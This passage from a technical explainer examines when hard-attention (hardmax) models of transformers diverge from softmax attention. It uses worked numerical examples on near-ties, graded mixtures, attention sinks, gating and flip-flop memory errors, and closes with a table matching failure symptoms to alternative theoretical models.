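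2. They remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output, and replace learned matrices with simple rules, such as "the key equals the query", wherever the model's behaviour allows.

The second step is essential because the first can produce an enormous program. When the task was to find the most frequent character in a string, a four-layer model translated into a program of 16,201,616 lines and a one-layer model into one of 56 lines. The second step reduced both to equivalent three-line programs.

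Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with up to four layers on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program extracted from a model matched the model's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Programs extracted from these | Did not generalise | Programs extracted from these |
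|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Extraction therefore works mainly on models that generalise to longer inputs, though some failures have a technical cause. For correctly nested brackets, extraction succeeded at maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed at 3 because the model did not work with linear layer normalisation.

D-RASP computes its averages with softmax, so these programs are not by themselves evidence of hard attention. Whether a program supports that conclusion depends on the attention it uses and whether hardmax would give the same answer. The last column below follows from the programs rather than from an experiment.

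| Task | Attention in the extracted program | Likely effect of hardmax |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a string without repeats | Select the previous token, then select the match | None |
| Nested brackets, depth 4 | Average all tokens equally | None |
| Sorting integers | Favour the smallest number above the current one | Errors at the end of the list |
| Nested brackets, depths 2 and 12 | Give opening and closing brackets different weights | Loss of one of the two counts |

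Copying uses the induction head from the theory of hard attention, and Huang and colleagues recovered this head without looking for it. The depth-4 program uses tied attention scores, for which softmax and average-hard attention give exactly the same weights.

In sorting, the head mixes several numbers larger than the current one, and the feed-forward network then picks the one with the most weight, so part of the selection happens outside attention. When the current number is the largest in the list, no candidate stands out, so attention becomes diffuse and the network responds by ending the list. Hardmax would instead select whichever token scored slightly higher, and the model could continue with a wrong number.

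Urrutia and colleagues also found clean attention patterns in their multi-step lookup tasks. Their model has 12 layers with one head each, and its attention is almost uniform at the start of training. By the time accuracy peaks, each head it relies on attends purely by position in the sequence or purely by the tokens themselves. On correctly solved inputs, idealised functions such as "copy the token i places back" describe what these heads do. The positional and symbolic scores do not measure hardness, since a uniform row scores highly on both, but the most heavily weighted position was the one these functions predict. In two layers, the head attended most to the right position but copied nothing from it, so an attention peak does not prove that a lookup took place.

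The extraction method covers only models with absolute position embeddings, which most current language models no longer use. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is too varied. They consider it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best-known candidate for such a program.

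## Where does the approximation give the wrong answer?

Hardmax can give the wrong answer on short inputs as well as long ones. Even in a row of two or three tokens, it can fail when the scores nearly tie, when the proportions of a mixture matter, or when the top-scoring token is a sink with little content.

### Near-ties

If two tokens have logits of 5 and 4.99 and values of 0 and 10, softmax gives them weights of about 0.5025 and 0.4975 and returns 4.975. Hardmax gives them weights of 1 and 0 and returns 0. If the second logit rises by 0.02, the softmax output becomes 5.025, while the hardmax output jumps to 10.

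With two tokens, changing the logit gap by δ changes each softmax weight by at most βδ/4, which is 0.005 here. Under hardmax, an arbitrarily small change in the gap can move the output by the full distance between two values. Rounding also matters, because the two original logits tie in bfloat16 and average-hard attention then returns 5.

This matters most in deeper layers, where the inputs are mixtures of tokens and, as described earlier, two logits can be arbitrarily close. Suppose a head in the next layer attends to two tokens, one with a logit of 2x, where x is the output of the head above, and one with a logit that is always 10. If the first layer uses softmax, 2x is 9.95, and the second head splits its weight almost evenly. If the first layer uses hardmax, the near-tie in the first head makes 2x either 0 or 20, so the second head gives the first token a weight of either 0.00005 or 0.99995.

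A near-tie causes little error if the tokens have similar values. With values of 10 and 10.1 instead of 0 and 10, hardmax would be wrong by only about 0.05. Treating near-ties as ties also helps, since the average of 0 and 10 is 5, close to the softmax output. But the weights then jump at whatever tolerance defines a near-tie. With a tolerance of 0.1, the second token gets a weight of 0.5 if its score is 0.099 behind and 0 if it is 0.101 behind, while softmax gives it about 0.475 in both cases.

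### Graded mixtures

Some heads use the proportions themselves to carry information. Kernel regression, a standard statistical method, estimates a function at a new point by averaging known values, with more weight on nearby points. Softmax attention can compute such an estimate exactly. Suppose three tokens store the values 10, 20 and 30 for the points 1, 2 and 3, and a query asks for the value at x. Let the token for point k have the logit

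−(x − k)² = 2xk − k² − x²

The last term is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the softmax output. The rest is the dot product of the query (2x, 1) and the key (k, −k²).

| Query x | Weights on 10, 20 and 30 | Softmax output | Hardmax output | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.08, 0.50, 0.41 | 23.3 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.6 | 0.05, 0.43, 0.52 | 24.8 | 30 | 26 |

Hardmax turns kernel regression into nearest-neighbour regression, whose output stays constant and then jumps at 2.5. The approximation is good when the stored points are close together. If they were 0.01 apart, the nearest value would never be wrong by more than 0.05. But if the stored values are noisy, averaging also reduces the noise. An equal average of 25 values with independent errors has a typical error one fifth that of a single value.

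A mixture of tokens can be the best output even when only one token matters, if the input does not determine which one. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) study a task in which the tokens are random vectors and one of them determines the target. In one version, the probability that token i is the relevant one is proportional to exp(νχᵢ), where χᵢ is the token's component along a hidden direction and ν is the signal strength. The target is the relevant token's component zᵢ along a second hidden direction.

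The prediction with the lowest expected squared error weights each zᵢ by the probability that token i is relevant. These probabilities are the softmax of the logits νχᵢ, so one softmax head can reach the lowest possible error. Sharper attention would put too much weight on the tokens most likely to be relevant.

The effect of overconfidence on error is easy to calculate in this model, because the zᵢ behave like independent values with mean 0 and variance 1. If the tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, with p₁ the largest, softmax has an expected squared error of 1 − Σpᵢ². Hardmax is exactly right with probability p₁ and otherwise returns an unrelated value, with an average squared error of 2, so its expected squared error is 2(1 − p₁).

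| Probabilities | Softmax error | Hardmax error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.66 | 1.20 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.10 |

Always answering 0 would give an error of 1, so hardmax does better than ignoring the input only if the top token is more likely than not to be the relevant one. As ν grows without limit, the relevant token becomes the one with the largest χᵢ, and selecting the top token is enough. The hardmax errors follow from the model's assumptions, whereas Duranthon and colleagues compare softmax with three softer or unnormalised alternatives, all of which do worse.

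Language models can still do a good deal when attention blends tokens instead of selecting one. Xue and colleagues trained models with 500 million parameters in which a second-order Taylor expansion, 1 + s + s²/2, replaced the exponential. This gives a logit of 10 only 61 times the weight of a logit of 0, instead of about 22,000 times. The models kept over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy on the language-understanding tasks, though that benchmark is forgiving and the models were trained with the expansion from the start.

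### Attention sinks

Suppose an attention sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and a content token has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10. Softmax returns 1, all of it from the content token. Hardmax returns 0 because it keeps only the sink, which has the larger weight.

Sinks are common in language models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often has the highest weight in 98% of heads. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) reports that the first token's weight averaged 46.7% in a standard model and 83% in one of its layers. The first token's weight can be low in the earliest layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B it jumps at around layer 2, along with the length of the token's vector.

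The size of a sink also depends on chance. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports average first-token weights of 46%, 9% and 41% in three training runs of one small model that differed only in their random seed.

The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot switch off when nothing in the context is relevant. It can get almost the same effect by putting the unneeded weight on a fixed token with a small value vector. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, found that the first token's value vector was 42% as long as those of later tokens in a standard model with 124 million parameters, and 36% as long in one with 350 million.

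Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a sink with this role must have a small value. If its weight is at least 1 − ε, the head's output has length at most δ, and no value is longer than V, then the length of the sink's value is at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and V = 1, the limit is 0.22.

Hardmax describes such a head well while it is switched off, because the output is close to zero either way. It fails when the head is partly on. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves a useful identity for a sink that has a logit b but no value. If Z is the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the real tokens, the weight of each real token is

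(its weight without the sink) × 1/(1 + exp(b − ln Z))

The second factor acts as a gate with a value between 0 and 1. In the example it is 0.1. If the content token's logit rises by 2.2, the gate rises to 0.5 and the output rises from 1 to 5. Under hardmax, except at a tie, the gate is either 0 or 1, so the output is either 0 or 10.

Other sinks have values of ordinary length and send the same information to many positions. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in trained vision transformers. Those with values less than a fifth of the usual length were mostly in early and middle layers, and those with ordinary values were mostly in deeper ones. Setting a sink's value to zero had little effect on the final representations if the value was short, but a clear effect if it was of ordinary length. Hardmax can be a good approximation for a sink with an ordinary value, because the sink supplies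 most of the output.

Treating the sink token's value as 0 is also a simplification in language models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of the first token, which acts as the sink, tend to point away from those of other tokens. Their average cosine similarity is about −0.2, compared with about 0.2 among later tokens. Shrinking the first token's values towards zero steadily raised perplexity, so the sink does more than absorb attention weight. They argue that it cancels the small contributions of many weakly relevant tokens.

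The hardmax approximation is worse when values cancel. If the sink in the example has a value of −1 instead of 0, softmax returns 0.1 and hardmax returns −1, so a head that outputs almost nothing appears active under hardmax. The softmax output reaches zero at a sink weight of about 0.91 and grows in magnitude above that. Head outputs in Llama similarly had the smallest norms at sink weights well below 1.

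### Gates and learned sink terms

Developers can give heads another way to contribute almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues multiply each head's output by a gate, a sigmoid function of the current token's vector. This reduced the average first-token weight from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in the most affected layer. In a model with 15 billion parameters, it also lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. The gate has to depend on the query token. When Wang tried a gate that depends only on each value vector, the first token received 7.1% of the weight, compared with 6.0% in the standard model.

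OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned sink term instead. Each head has an extra logit in the softmax denominator that belongs to no token and has no value vector. Wang found that in gpt-oss-20b this term receives 34% of the weight in layers that attend to the whole context and 48% in layers that attend only to a recent window. The first token received 0.3% in the window layers, but still received 9% to 17% in half of the full-context layers. Its value vector there was at least as long as usual, which suggests that those heads use it as content.

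Hardmax affects the two designs differently. With a gate after softmax, a content token can have a weight near 1 while the gate reduces its value from 10 to 1, so switching to hardmax changes little. A learned sink term still competes with the tokens inside softmax, and hardmax still returns 0 in the example. The identity above suggests a better approximation, which applies hardmax only to the real tokens and keeps the soft gate. In the example, this gives 0.1 × 10 = 1, the correct output. This approximation works if one token dominates the weight left after the sink's share, which needs a separate test.

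### Flip-flop errors

Hard attention can also make a task look easier than it is for a trained model. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied a memory task with three instructions: write, ignore and read. A bit follows each instruction. After "read", the model must give the bit that followed the latest "write". For "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0.

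A two-layer transformer with one head per layer can solve this. The first layer marks the bits that follow a "write", and the second selects the latest marked bit. The proof uses hard attention and then approximates it with softmax.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 256 instructions, 80% of which were "ignore", with the rest split evenly between "write" and "read". The models appeared perfect on new sequences of this kind, but they made rare, irregular errors on sequences of the same length when 98% or 10% of the instructions were "ignore". Error rates varied widely between random seeds and even between stages of one training run. A one-layer LSTM with a twentieth as much training made no errors in any of 100 runs.

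One explanation is dilution. A head that ignores irrelevant bits still has to separate the latest write from earlier ones. A training sequence has about 26 writes, and a sequence with 10% "ignore" has about 115. Suppose the latest write's logit is 4 above those of all the others, and only writes have nonzero values. The latest write then gets 0.69 of the weight on writes in the first case and 0.32 in the second. If all the earlier writes stored the opposite bit, softmax would favour the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second, while hardmax would give the right answer in both. Random earlier bits mostly cancel out, which would make such errors rare.

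Another explanation is that attention is hard but goes to the wrong position. Liu and colleagues analyse a one-layer model that represents position i as a number proportional to i. Its logits can contain a term proportional to i·j, where i is the query's position and j is the key's. They prove that the model can be correct at every length only if this term is zero. Suppose that a token's logit increases by 5 if the token is a write, and that the positional term is 0.00001·i·j. The table shows what happens when the only write is at position 1 and the main competitor is the query's own position.

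| Query position | Logit of the write | Logit of the query's own position | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 | 2.5 | The write |
| 800 | 5.0 | 6.4 | Its own position |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 10.0 | Its own position |

By position 1,000, the head puts most of its attention on the wrong tokens. A negative term would cause the opposite error, favouring an early write over a recent one. A small trained model behaved much like the one in the table. It was trained on sequences of 500 tokens. On a sequence of 834 tokens with two writes, its attention was correct at early positions but had moved entirely to recent, irrelevant tokens by the end.

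Sharper attention therefore fixes only some of the errors. When Liu and colleagues penalised diffuse attention during training, errors became about ten times rarer, but some heads focused sharply on the wrong write. Changing the softmax temperature did not remove the errors. Training on an equal mixture of sequences with three different proportions of "ignore", including 98% and 10%, worked best. They found no errors in 6 of 25 such runs.

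In some models without the penalty, the wrong token had the highest attention weight, but the answer was still right because the correct token had a larger value vector and so contributed more to the output. Replacing softmax with hardmax would make such a head attend only to the wrong token.

Later work has focused on position. Jerad and colleagues connect flip-flop errors to tie-breaking, as described earlier. *TRA* (2025) proposes a different attention rule and tests it on the flip-flop task. It starts from the hypothesis that information about content and position conflicts in standard attention. If so, making softmax sharper is not enough to prevent these errors, because the logits can rank the wrong token first.

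### Choosing a different model

The best theoretical model depends on why the hardmax approximation fails. One of the four alternatives that cover most cases is log-length-scaled softmax, which Huang and colleagues use in the limit transformer.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Model to use |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny change in a logit reverses the hardmax output but barely changes the softmax output | Near-tie between tokens with different values | Exact softmax |
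| Several tokens have equal weights, and the output is their mean or a count | Ties that the task needs | Average-hard attention |
| The output changes smoothly with the proportions of the weights | Graded mixture | Exact softmax |
| The top token has most of the weight but contributes little | Attention sink | Exact softmax, or hard selection among the real tokens with a soft gate |
| The right token has the highest logit, but many weaker ones together outweigh it | Dilution | Exact softmax, or log-length-scaled softmax if the model scales its logits |
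| Nearly all the weight is on one token, but it is the wrong one | Position outweighs content in the logits | Average-hard attention with the trained logits, not idealised ones |
| Small weights become exactly zero, and counts fail on long inputs | Rounding | Fixed-precision softmax |
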